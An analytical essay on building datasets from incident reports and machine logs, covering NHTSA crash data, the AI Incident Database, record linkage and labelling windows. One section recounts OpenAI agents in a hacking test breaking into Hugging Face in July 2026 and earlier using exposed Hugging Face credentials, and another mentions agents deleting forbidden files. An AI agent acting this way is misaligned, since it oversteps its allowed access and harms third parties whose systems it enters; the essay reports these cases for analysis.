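The AI Incident Database includes a case in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces parts of two news reports about it. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated and one was in critical condition. According to the other, 24 were sent to hospital. Both can be true, since not everyone who needed treatment went to hospital, but a program that compared the numbers might well conclude that there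 were two accidents. The reproduced passages date the accident only to a Wednesday, so the publication dates are needed to work out the exact date.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has received duplicates on a larger scale. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with driver assistance or with an automated driving system, which does all of the driving in at least some conditions. Under earlier versions of the rule, a vehicle's manufacturer, its software developer and the company operating it might all have had to report the same crash. NHTSA explains in a 2026 filing, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, that the duplicates had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion when it was not immediately clear that a report was about a known crash. Since June 2025 one company's report has been enough, unless another company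 has materially different information.

Updates also add rows. NHTSA expects about 9,129 initial reports and 445 updates a year, so counting every row as a crash will overstate the total by about 5 percent. The agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, describes fields that help to avoid this. An update keeps the original report's number but gets a new version number, and the Same Incident ID field links reports of the same crash. NHTSA warns that this ID can be missing or wrong if a company left out or mistyped a detail such as the vehicle's identification number.

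When analysts merge incident reports, missing a duplicate counts one event twice, and merging reports of different events removes an event from the count. Analysts can reduce both errors by merging only when the machine, place and time all fit, and by keeping a separate list of which reports support which event so that they can undo a merge later.

Duplicate reports of an incident can also be useful, because different people notice different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Employees of the US air traffic organisation supplied 7 percent of the reports in the aviation regulator's database, and added information to another 7 percent that had already come from other sources.

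Russo and colleagues tested whether software could link new reports to known incidents, which editors of the AI Incident Database do by hand. They used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and set aside 475 reports for testing. Each method ranked the known incidents by how closely their text resembled a test report's title and description. BM25, an older search method that compares words, put the right incident among its top three for 58.4 percent of the test reports. The best method, a small language model trained on other reports from the database, did so for 98.2 percent. It converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When it had only the titles, its score fell to 77.2 percent.

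The top-three share of 98.2 percent is useful to a curator who picks from a list of three, but automatic linking depends on how often the right incident comes first. Russo and colleagues do not report that share directly, but they do report an average score of 0.963, where first place counts as 1, second as a half and third as a third. This implies that the right incident came first for about 94 to 95 percent of the reports. In a further experiment, they sorted the training reports by date and added them in five batches. The top-three share was 92.1 percent after the first batch, 88.3 percent after the third and 95.3 percent after the fifth. By the same arithmetic, the right incident came first for only about 90 or 91 percent of the reports after the fifth batch.

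All of the test reports belonged to incidents already on the list, so Russo and colleagues did not test whether the software could recognise a report that has no match. An editor needs to know whether a report has a match before opening a new incident. The method always produces a ranking, so a report about a new event would also get a best match, and accepting that match would merge two events.

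### Severity, redactions and events without a category

If the bent upright gives way a week later and a pallet falls where somebody had been standing a minute before, anyone who then rates the shift leader's report will be inclined to call the collision serious, even though the same collision was earlier rated "minor". Analysts should therefore store the date of each rating and what the rater knew at the time. Rating the harm that occurred separately from the harm that could have occurred also helps, because Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes both harmful events and near misses, and a single severity score would mix the two.

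The recorded severity of a crash can also change as new facts arrive. NHTSA requires companies to update a report when they learn something materially new about, for example, the worst alleged injury. It expects updates for about 9 percent of driver-assistance reports and 4 percent of the more urgent reports on automated driving. Its charts use the latest version of each report, and companies have had less time to update reports on recent crashes, so those crashes may look milder than they will turn out to be. To compare months fairly, analysts can use each report as it stood a fixed time after the crash, such as 60 days.

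Some narratives are redacted because companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. An analyst can fill in the outcome and the system's status for these crashes but has to record the cause as "withheld" rather than "not stated", because NHTSA has the answer. A fixed phrase replaces the redacted text in the public file, so a program can find these cases easily.

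NHTSA also removes the day from every date and the last six digits of each vehicle identification number. This reasonably protects the people involved, but it means outsiders can date an event only to the month. Using the report date instead would not help much, because some reports aren't due until the 15th of the month after the company hears of the crash. A company that learns of a crash on 1 June may report it to NHTSA on 15 July.

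An incident form may have no category that fits an event. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record's registry of AI incidents, draws on a September 2026 report to NHTSA. A Tesla with its automated system driving went over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles an hour with two riders aboard. The entry describes this as a crash with "other fixed object", which was probably the nearest choice on the form, so a count of fixed-object crashes would include the pothole along with walls and bollards. The entry lists the severity as a minor injury with hospitalisation because one rider alleged that they had sought medical care. Its timeline gives the date as 1 September, though a note explains that the sources give only the month. Copying that date into a dataset would make it look exact when the crash could have happened on any of 30 days.

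Most category lists need an "other" option, and somebody has to read the reports filed under it. If several describe pothole strikes, analysts can add a category for them and reclassify the earlier reports, provided they kept the original text. NHTSA has a similar problem when a company enters "Unknown, see Narrative" as the type of system engaged. The agency leaves these crashes out of its charts and puts them in a separate file, so readers of the charts could easily overlook them.

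### Which events people have to report

Reporting rules determine much of what reaches an analyst. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out which crashes companies must report. Article 73 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported to national authorities.

| | NHTSA's order | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, 106 of them in 2026 | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
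| What harm counts | A death, someone taken to hospital for treatment, a struck pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployment. For automated driving, also a tow-away and some property damage | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
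| Link to the system | The system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end | The system caused the incident, or there is a reasonable likelihood that it did |
| Deadline | Five days after the company has notice of the crash. For less severe crashes in automated driving, the 15th of the next month | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |

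The third row has the largest effect on a dataset. NHTSA's test depends on timing, so a company must report a crash even if another driver was entirely to blame. This suits people calculating rates, who can judge causes later by one standard for all the crashes. Under Article 73, the provider judges the cause before reporting. Incidents where the AI system's role was hard to establish are therefore likely to be under-represented, and these may include many AI agent failures that outsiders cannot reconstruct.

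Article 73 also covers events that don't happen at one clear moment. For example, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects applicants for six months may breach their fundamental rights, and the time field should record the whole six months. The two rules seldom apply to the same event, because the EU regulates the safety of road vehicles mainly through separate legislation.

Small differences in definitions can change which crashes are counted. NHTSA treats a system as "engaged" if the driver tried to switch it on, even if the system rejected the attempt. If a driver switches off Tesla's FSD ten seconds before a crash that sends someone to hospital, the crash belongs in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's own figures, which count a crash only if FSD was active within the five seconds before it.

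NHTSA has also changed its reporting thresholds. Before 16 June 2025, a company had to report any driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle was towed away. It now has to report such a crash only if it meets one of the other criteria. The agency used to require reports of all crashes in automated driving, but has since added conditions for those with only property damage. An operator must still report a crash in which its driverless taxi hits a post and does $400 of damage, but not one in which another car bumps into the taxi and does the same damage. A fall in the number of reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore result from the rule change alone.

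Companies must report alleged crashes even if they haven't verified them, but they can only report crashes they hear about. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes than one without, because it knows about more of them. A report count alone can't show how many crashes went unreported.

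Where reporting is voluntary, people choose what to write about. Kornilova and colleagues say the AI Incident Database over-represents events that drew media or academic attention. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary system for learning from failures will not work if those responsible fear that reporting to a regulator will lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account. Analysts would then have more duplicates to merge.

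NHTSA issued the current version of its order on 24 April 2025. It took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. In 2026 the agency sought a three-year extension of its approval to collect the reports. After receiving 14 public comments, it decided not to change the order.

An EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 73 uses the high-risk category to determine who must report, so it will probably produce few reports before then.

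### How well language models classify reports

Reading reports by hand takes time, and the AI Incident Database keeps growing. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that has processed the whole database with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet. The model first summarises an incident, identifies the harms and assigns risk categories. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. This second request includes only structured information about the harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. The tool stores a short justification for every decision.

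Mylius's spot checks suggest that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 percent of incidents. He gives no sample size, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A few ratings were much further apart, in some cases because the source reports were inconsistent or lacked detail. Disagreement was more common for harms whose rating depends on wording than for countable harms. Mylius advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

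The tracker that displays these classifications is now a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test on ten incidents. Two people with AI research backgrounds read the reports and independently classified each incident in five ways, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. Eight language models classified the same incidents.

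The two reviewers often disagreed about severity. Their weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.31 across 100 severity ratings. It was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, but with only ten ratings. Both reviewers had the same instructions and reports, and were told not to use outside knowledge. MIT attributes the disagreement to differences in experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgement.

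Several models given the original instructions agreed with the consensus on severity, the broad type of risk and its cause at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This comparison is lenient, because the reviewers built the consensus from their own ratings and each would probably agree with it more often than with the other reviewer. The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

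The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the ratings, especially those that differed from the consensus, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications. But the team developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents that it used for the final score, so the instructions may work less well on other incidents. On the classifications with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points. MIT plans to run a larger study and hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

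When the team ran each model three times on every incident, Opus 4.6 repeated its own answers most often, at an average of 94 percent, and Haiku 4.5 least often, at 69 percent. Haiku 4.5 was still among the three models that agreed best with the consensus on severity. Anyone who labels incidents with such a model should store the model's version and instructions with each label, because a second run on the same report may give a different answer.

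## Matching each report to the right stretch of log

Each report is now a row with an event type, one or two possible machines and a time interval. The analyst still has to find the part of the log that recorded the same event. Statisticians call this *record linkage*, which means deciding which records in two files refer to the same thing when they share no reliable identifier. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, credits the first automatic method to Newcombe and colleagues, who in 1959 linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. They used names, initials and birthplaces, none of which was fully reliable. Their program found about 98.3 percent of the true pairs, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong.

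Unlike birth and marriage records, an incident report and a robot's log have few fields in common, and the most useful one, the time, is often the vaguest.

### Narrowing the search

Suppose each robot in the warehouse makes six hard stops a day on average. The fleet then makes 108,000 in 90 days, and comparing each with 40 reports gives 4.32 million pairs. Most linkage projects avoid comparing every pair by *blocking*, which means comparing only records that agree on something both files record accurately. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (Sadinle, 2016) gives the example of census studies that compare only people with the same postal code. In the warehouse, the block is one robot on one day, which leaves about six stops for each report and about 240 pairs in total. For a complaint about an AI agent, the block would usually be the customer's account.

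Blocking also reduces the evidence a match needs. If one of 108,000 stops is the right one, the evidence has to favour a stop by more than 100,000 to 1 before that stop is more likely to be right than wrong. With six candidates, the evidence only has to favour it by more than 5 to 1.

The drawback is that nobody will look at a pair outside the block. If the shift leader's "she" could mean R-086 or R-117, the analyst has to search both logs, because searching the wrong one can only produce a false match or no match.

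### Finding the offset between the clocks

The analyst then compares the robot's clock with the clock the staff use, which may be on a wall or a phone. This requires events that both the staff and the robot recorded, and that the analyst can match with certainty without using the time. Restarts work well because, when a technician restarts R-117, the work order contains the serial number and a time, and the log contains the restart.

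Suppose there are five such restarts, and the log's time minus the work order's time is 59, 60, 60, 61 and 214 minutes. The median is 60, so the robot's clock is probably an hour ahead, perhaps because of a time zone setting. The median is safer than the mean, which is 91 minutes because one technician wrote down when the job began instead of when the robot restarted.

Pairing each report with the nearest stop and averaging the differences would greatly underestimate the clock error, even if the clock were an hour wrong. The nearest stop is chosen for being close to the reported time, and it may fall before or after that time, so positive and negative differences would partly cancel.

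A few restarts are enough to find an error of whole hours. If the times people write down have a standard deviation of ten minutes, the average over four restarts has a standard error of five minutes. Detecting the 94 seconds by which R-117's clock had drifted on day 41 would take about 160 restarts, so the door sensors are a better tool for drift. An error of 94 seconds hardly matters, though, when the time in the report is uncertain by ten minutes.

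The differences that remain after subtracting the offset show how accurately people record times. They may understate the errors in the reports, since a technician fills in a work order on the spot, while a shift leader may write from memory the next day. Where possible, the analyst should estimate the standard deviation from reports whose event is confirmed by other evidence, such as a photograph of the damaged rack showing the robot's serial number.

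### What an agreement is worth

Once the clocks are aligned, the analyst lists every log event in the block that could be the one reported. For a collision, the list should include hard stops, sudden restarts and gaps in the records.

Each candidate then needs a score. The standard method comes from Fellegi and Sunter, who in 1969 put the approach of Newcombe and colleagues on a mathematical footing. For each field that the two records share, they use two probabilities:

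- m is the chance that the field agrees when the two records describe the same event.
- u is the chance that it agrees when they describe different events.

A field's weight is log(m/u) if the field agrees and log((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it disagrees. The score of a pair is the sum of its weights, which equals the logarithm of the product of the ratios.

Reports often mention that a robot was carrying a full pallet, which the log can confirm because a loaded robot draws more current. In 30 pairs that the analysts know to be true, the log agrees with the report about the load in 27, so m = 0.9. In 200 pairs that they know to be false, it agrees in 40, so u = 0.2. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Disagreement divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so here it is stronger evidence than agreement. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) also estimates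 m and u by counting agreements among pairs of known status.

Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence of a match. In the entity resolution survey's example, two records that share the name Xander are more likely to match than two that share the name John. In a log, a fault code that appears in one stop in a thousand has a u of 0.001, so if m were 0.9, agreement on it would multiply the odds of a match by 900.

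A missing field normally adds nothing to the match weight. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (2020) assumes that values go missing at random, as often in true pairs as in false ones, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. That assumption fails when a collision cuts the power, because the missing reading is then a sign that something happened. In that case the analyst should treat "no data" as a value with its own m and u.

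Adding the weights also assumes that, among true pairs and among false pairs, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another. A report that mentions both a full pallet and a long braking distance violates this assumption, since loaded robots take longer to stop. Counting each at 4.5 to 1 gives about 20 to 1 for the two together, when the correct figure may be little more than 4.5 to 1. The survey describes work by Xu and colleagues (2019), who found that allowing for such dependence improved matching when the fields were poor at telling records apart and made little difference when they were good at it. The fields in reports and logs are mostly poor at it.

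### The 15:10 report

R-117 works a late shift one day, from 10:00 to 18:00. A colleague of the shift leader reports that R-117 hit something "around 15:10" with a full pallet on board. The log contains three hard stops, at 15:02, 15:25 and 16:10. The motor current shows a heavy load only before the 15:25 stop.

The standard deviation of the reported time is ten minutes. For the time field, m is the chance that someone would write 15:10 about a stop that happened d minutes away from it, which follows the normal curve. For u, the analyst can assume that a report about something else could give any of the shift's 480 minutes with equal probability. The ratio is then

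m/u = (480 / (10 × √(2π))) × exp(−d² / 200) ≈ 19.1 × exp(−d² / 200)

| Hard stop | Minutes from 15:10 | Time ratio | Load ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | 8 before | 13.9 | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| 15:25 | 15 after | 6.2 | 4.5 | 28.0 |
| 16:10 | 60 after | under 0.000001 | 0.125 | under 0.000001 |

If one of the three stops is the right one and all were equally likely beforehand, the 15:25 stop has a probability of 28.0 / (28.0 + 1.74), or about 94 percent, of being the right one. The 15:02 stop is closer in time, but the evidence from the load outweighs that.

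The collision may not have caused a hard stop at all, though, so the analyst has to allow the answer "no match". Suppose that from past experience one report in ten describes an event with no hard stop in the log. The other 90 percent is divided equally among the three stops, so each starts with 0.3, and "no match" starts with 0.1 and a ratio of 1:

probability of a stop = (0.3 × its product) / (0.1 + 0.3 × sum of the products)

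The 15:25 stop now has a probability of 93 percent, the 15:02 stop 6 percent and "no match" 1 percent. If half of all reports had no stop in the log, the 15:25 stop would have 86 percent and "no match" 9 percent. Including "no match" changes little when one candidate fits well. It matters most when none does, because without it the least bad candidate would still get nearly all of the probability.

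The 94 percent also depends on uncertain numbers. If m is estimated at 0.9 from 30 pairs, its true value could easily be 0.75, which would reduce the figure to 84 percent. If people's times were accurate to five minutes instead of ten, the figure would be 59 percent, because 15 minutes would then be a large error. It makes sense to run the calculation with a few plausible values before trusting the answer.

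### A clock that is an hour wrong

Now suppose that R-117's clock was an hour fast and nobody noticed. The stops really happened at 14:02, 14:25 and 15:10, so the one logged at 16:10 matches the reported time to the minute. With the corrected times, and before the "no match" option is added, that stop has a probability of 99.9 percent even though its load doesn't match the report. Adding the option lowers this to 88 percent, with 12 percent for "no match" and about 0.1 percent for the stop logged at 15:25.

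So the same report and the same log support two different matches, each with a high score. Neither score reveals the mistake, because each calculation assumes its clock setting is correct. Comparing the two denominators helps a little. The denominator is 9.0 for an accurate clock and 0.82 for one that is an hour fast, so this report fits an accurate clock about 11 times better. One report could be misleading, but multiplying the ratios from all of a robot's reports is a reasonable check on the offset that the analyst found from the restarts.

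The normal curve makes things worse by treating a 45-minute error as almost impossible, when people do sometimes write the wrong hour. If the analyst allows a 5 percent chance that the written time is worthless and could fall anywhere in the shift, the stop logged at 15:25 keeps an 8 percent probability in the fast-clock case, and a reviewer would at least see it listed. Sadinle's approach also suits this problem. He sorts disagreement into levels, such as mild, moderate and extreme, and each level can have its own m and u estimated from the data without a curve.

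### Linking, leaving and asking a person

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links a pair, leaves it unlinked, or marks it as a possible link for a person to review. The analyst chooses two tolerable error rates, one for linking false pairs and one for failing to link true ones. Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule meets those rates while sending as few pairs as possible to review, provided that m and u are correct and the pairs are independent. In practice, the error rates often differ from those the model predicts. According to the entity resolution survey, the people who matched the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey set their thresholds by inspecting lists of candidate pairs.

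Tepping suggested in 1968 that the choice should depend on the consequences of each mistake. Suppose a false link creates five hours of later work, a missed link creates three, and a review takes half an hour. If p is the probability that the pair matches, linking creates 5 × (1 − p) hours of work on average and leaving the pair unlinked creates 3p. Linking takes the least time when p is above 90 percent, leaving the pair unlinked takes the least when p is below about 17 percent, and anything in between should go to a reviewer. The 15:25 stop should be linked, since its probability is 93 percent. Under the more pessimistic assumption about missing stops, the probability is 86 percent, so a reviewer should check it.

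The pairs are not independent, however, because each stop can belong to only one collision. Suppose another worker reports that R-117 hit something "about 15:30", also with a full pallet, and the two writers confirm that they saw different collisions. The new report fits the 15:25 stop even better than the earlier one does, with a product of 76 against 28. The most plausible arrangement therefore gives the 15:25 stop to the new report and the 15:02 stop to the earlier one. The probability that the earlier report belongs to the 15:25 stop falls from 93 percent to about 6 percent, although the report itself has not changed. An analyst who handled the reports one at a time would have matched both to the 15:25 stop and left the 15:02 stop unlabelled.

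A simple program links the pairs in descending order of weight, removing each record once it has been used. This can miss the set of links with the highest total weight. Suppose report A has a weight of 5 with stop X and 4 with stop Y, and report B has a weight of 4 with X and −3 with Y. The program links A to X and leaves B unlinked, for a total of 5. Linking A to Y and B to X gives 8. Jaro (1989), who matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, to a later survey, solved the problem by choosing the set with the highest total, which standard algorithms can find quickly. Sadinle goes further and estimates the whole set of links at once, with an explicit value for a record that has no match, and can leave uncertain parts of the set unresolved.

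All of this assumes that each event appears at most once in each file, which is true only if the analysts have already dealt with duplicate reports and grouped the log records of each collision.

Each label should be stored with the matched log event and its probability, the runner-up and its probability, and the clock offset, m and u used in the calculation. If somebody later finds that R-117's clock was an hour fast, they can pick out the affected labels and match them again. If the label records only "collision at 15:25", they can't tell a 93 percent match from a guess.

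### Simpler methods, and language models

Many datasets match each report to the log event nearest in time. This picks the wrong event whenever an unrelated one is closer to the written time than the real one. For example, assume the log's clock is perfect, the written times have errors with a standard deviation of ten minutes, and unrelated hard stops happen at random moments. With six unrelated stops a day, the method picks the wrong stop for about one report in six. With 24 a day, it is wrong almost half the time. It also returns a match even when the reported event left no trace in the log.

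One way to match a report is to accept any event within a fixed window around its written time. A window of ten minutes on each side would contain the true stop for 68 percent of the reports. A window of 20 minutes on each side would contain it for 95 percent, but 39 percent of these wider windows would also contain an unrelated stop. For the 15:10 report, the ten-minute window contains only the 15:02 stop. The 20-minute window also contains the 15:25 stop, and this method gives no way to choose between the two.

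Language models are useful because reports describe things in words that appear in no log field. A model can infer that "she was groaning under the weight" refers to a heavy load. But it cannot read a robot's whole log for every report, and, like the text-matching method that Russo and colleagues tested, it may pick a plausible event when the right one is missing. Its stated confidence cannot be read as a probability until someone has checked it against known pairs. It is safer to have the model judge only whether one field agrees, and to estimate m and u for its judgments from those pairs, so that its mistakes lower the weight given to its judgments.

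| Method | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in time | Events are rare and both times are exact | The log is busy, the report is vague or a clock is wrong |
| Fixed window | A machine wrote the report's time and another field can confirm the match | The window is too narrow for people's errors or wide enough to include other events |
| Probabilistic | There are several weak clues and some pairs of known status | m, u or the clock offset is wrong, or two fields repeat the same evidence |
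| Language model | The clues are in free text or the two records name their fields differently | The log is long, no true match exists, or nobody has checked its confidence |

### Matching alerts to logs at ByteDance

Cloud companies face a similar task every day. When too many customers' requests fail, a monitoring system alerts engineers, who have to find the relevant entries among billions of log lines. *LogPilot* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool for this at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service. An alert is much easier to match than a human report because a machine records its time. More than 96 percent of Volcano Engine's alerts also include details that appear in the logs, such as an account number, server name or error code, though the field names often differ.

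LogPilot uses a language model to handle the differing names, but the model doesn't read the whole log. It receives the alert's definition, a few sample log lines and the grammar of the company's search language, and writes a short program. The program fetches the lines from the right time window that meet the alert's exact conditions and collects the identifiers of the failed requests. LogPilot then uses each identifier to find all the other lines about that request, across every machine that handled it. The matching relies on account and request numbers, with time used only to narrow the search.

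The model often gets the program wrong at first. Jiang and colleagues had a person rate the programs for 60 alerts from 0 to 1. The average was 0.727 when the model had one attempt, and 0.984 when it could see the results and errors and revise the program up to three times. Without the sample log lines, the programs were mostly unusable. The same problem may arise when a model is given an incident report and a description of the log format but no actual log.

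To test the whole tool, the team needed alerts with known causes, so they took 202 alerts from four services, dating from mid-June to mid-July 2025. Engineers had diagnosed a large portion of them at the time and written up their findings in failure reviews. Two doctoral students and two experienced engineers went through the available evidence for each alert, agreed on a short account of the cause and named the components at fault.

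These labels are better than most, since the engineers who wrote the reviews had worked on the failures themselves. But the team sampled from alerts that people could analyse by hand, so the most obscure failures are probably missing. Annotators who have read that the database was at fault are also likely to find evidence for it in the log. And the four agreed on the account of each cause by discussion, so a reader cannot tell how often they would have disagreed working alone.

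An analyst who matches a report to the correct stretch of log still has to establish what it shows. Finding the right lines did not guarantee the right diagnosis for LogPilot, which named exactly the same components as the annotators for 152 of the 202 alerts, or 75 percent. Its three most likely candidates included all of the labelled components for 189 alerts.

### One intrusion in two companies' records

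After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had traces of the break-in and OpenAI had logs of the test the agents came from. For several days, neither company knew that these records were of the same event.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is a familiar kind of incident report. It places the intrusion "over a weekend" without giving an hour, and describes the model behind the agents as "still not known". Hugging Face had replaced the passwords and access keys that the intruders obtained. The report was based on a log of more than 17,000 actions, which the company had analysed with the help of a language model, but the public report names no credential, server or account that an outsider could have searched for.

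According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's security team to strange activity in the company's research systems, which the team traced to a test of hacking skills. Nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. A program that compared times would probably have rejected a link, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the weekend of the intrusion.

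On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a video of an OpenAI talk, dates the customer enquiry to 16 July rather than 17 July, so even careful accounts written within weeks can differ by a day.

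According to OpenAI's report, the shared credentials made it *possible* that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This caution was reasonable because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too, so u was small but not negligible. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. It is hard to see how those could appear in an unrelated break-in. The following day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out the intrusion, so the match filled in the field that Hugging Face had to leave blank.

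On 26 May, other OpenAI agents had used six Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. The company, target and type of credential were the same as in the July incident, but OpenAI found no evidence of a connection, and the May agents were working on an unrelated task. Matching on the individual credentials keeps the two events separate, whereas matching on "OpenAI agents used Hugging Face credentials" would have merged them.

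Companies that publish incident reports could make such matches easier by including a fingerprint of each stolen credential, which is a short code computed from the credential that does not reveal it. With fingerprints, OpenAI could have searched its logs for the July credentials as soon as the report appeared. Once two companies know they have records of the same event, they can also easily compare their clocks. A request sent from one company's servers to the other's appears in both logs, and the difference between the two recorded times gives the clock offset to within the few seconds the request spent in transit.

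## Choosing the time window and unit that carry the label

After matching a report to a robot and a time in the log, the analyst still has to decide how much of the log around that time to label, because every unit in the dataset needs a label. Suppose R-117 stood still for five minutes after a collision while someone moved a fallen box. At ten records a second, the stoppage is 3,000 records. If the analyst applies the collision label to everything from 30 minutes before the reported time to 30 minutes after it, 36,000 records carry the label, and only about 8 percent of them come from the stoppage.

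Treating all 40 reports this way would put a false label on 1.32 million records. Specificity would still be 99.97 percent because the fleet writes 5.2 billion records in 90 days, so anyone who checks only specificity will think the labels are excellent.

### Narrow and wide windows

A narrower window seems the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Assume that people's written times have the same ten-minute standard deviation as before, and that they mean the start of the stoppage. Averaged over many reports, the results are:

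| Window centred on the written time | Share of the stoppage inside the window | Share of labelled records that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19% | 19% |
| 20 minutes | 66% | 17% |
| 60 minutes | almost 100% | 8% |
| Whole eight-hour shift | 100% | 1% |

Cutting the window from 20 minutes to five barely improves the labels, and the five-minute window misses the stoppage completely for about 63 percent of reports. When the reported time is uncertain, a narrow window mostly puts a precise label at the wrong time.

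If the report matches a particular hard stop, the analyst can label the records more accurately by starting the label at the hard stop and ending it when the wheels turn again, which gives the right 3,000 records. But wheel speed then defines the label, so a detector that reads wheel speed can reproduce the label almost perfectly without having learned anything about collisions. The analyst should score such a detector on events that someone confirmed without using wheel speed.

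The window also doesn't have to be symmetrical around the failure. Someone looking for the cause needs the log before it, and someone studying the damage needs the log after it. Wittkopp (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*, searched for causes in the three seconds before each failure, using logs from Android phones that had failed during field tests. For 80 of the failures, the company's engineers had marked the lines that explained what went wrong. Each three-second window held between 305 and 11,209 lines, and only 3 to 50 of them were part of the explanation, so most of the window was irrelevant even when the failure time was precise.

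Some analysts add a third label, "unknown", for records close to an event, and leave those records out of training and scoring. Leaving them out of training is reasonable, but leaving them out of scoring makes the detector look better than it is. The records just before a collision, when a robot is braking and swerving, are among the hardest to judge, and a detector in the warehouse would have to judge them.

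### Labels on whole runs

Analysts can answer many questions without knowing where in the log an event happened. To count the runs of an AI agent that include a forbidden file deletion, they need only one label per transcript, and an error of an hour in the reported time does no harm unless it places the deletion in another run.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to do something wrong. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an incident at each step, whatever the task. About 5 percent of its 50-step runs and 63 percent of its 1,000-step runs will contain an incident. An agent that takes on longer tasks will therefore look far more dangerous when each run gets a single label, so analysts should also report incidents per step or per hour.

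Whole-run labels are also of little use for building a monitor that should stop an agent before it deletes the files. The monitor has to decide at each step whether to stop the agent, and the label on a 1,000-step transcript doesn't identify the step that mattered.

### Learning from groups

There is a way to train a detector on small units when only the large ones have labels. The analyst treats each window as a group and claims only that a positive group contains at least one positive unit. Machine-learning researchers call this multiple-instance learning. The model gives each unit its own probability p of containing the event, and if the units are independent, these combine into a probability for the group:

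probability that the group contains an event = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Training then compares this figure with the group's label. A 20-minute window contains 120 ten-second units. If the model gives each unit a 1 percent chance, the group's chance is 70 percent, which is far too high for a quiet group. To get a quiet group down to 5 percent, the model must give ordinary units about 0.04 percent each. In a positive group, it can keep the group's probability high by giving a large probability to one or two units that look unlike anything in the quiet groups.

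Wide windows work much better for labelling a group of records ("at least one is from the stoppage") than for labelling each record. When written times are as uncertain as those above, a 20-minute window contains some part of the stoppage for 77 percent of reports and a 60-minute window does for 99.8 percent, so the group label is nearly always true for the 60-minute window.

The method can still learn the wrong thing. If a technician restarts the robot after every collision, each positive group contains a restart, and the model may learn to detect restarts instead of collisions. It would still score very well on groups, so finding the mistake requires a sample of groups in which somebody has labelled the individual units.

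Wittkopp tested a similar method on the logs of three supercomputers, whose lines experts had already labelled normal or abnormal. To imitate a monitoring system that records only the approximate time of a failure, he marked every line within a fixed time of an abnormal line as "unknown" and treated the rest as normal. The part he used of the log from Thunderbird, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories, has 226,287 abnormal lines. Windows of 20 seconds on either side of these lines contain 2,924,896 lines in total, of which under 8 percent are abnormal. In the log from Blue Gene/L (BGL), about 73 percent of the lines in the same windows are abnormal. A window that suits one machine can be useless on another because machines log at different rates. BGL wrote a line every four seconds on average, while Thunderbird wrote more than six a second.

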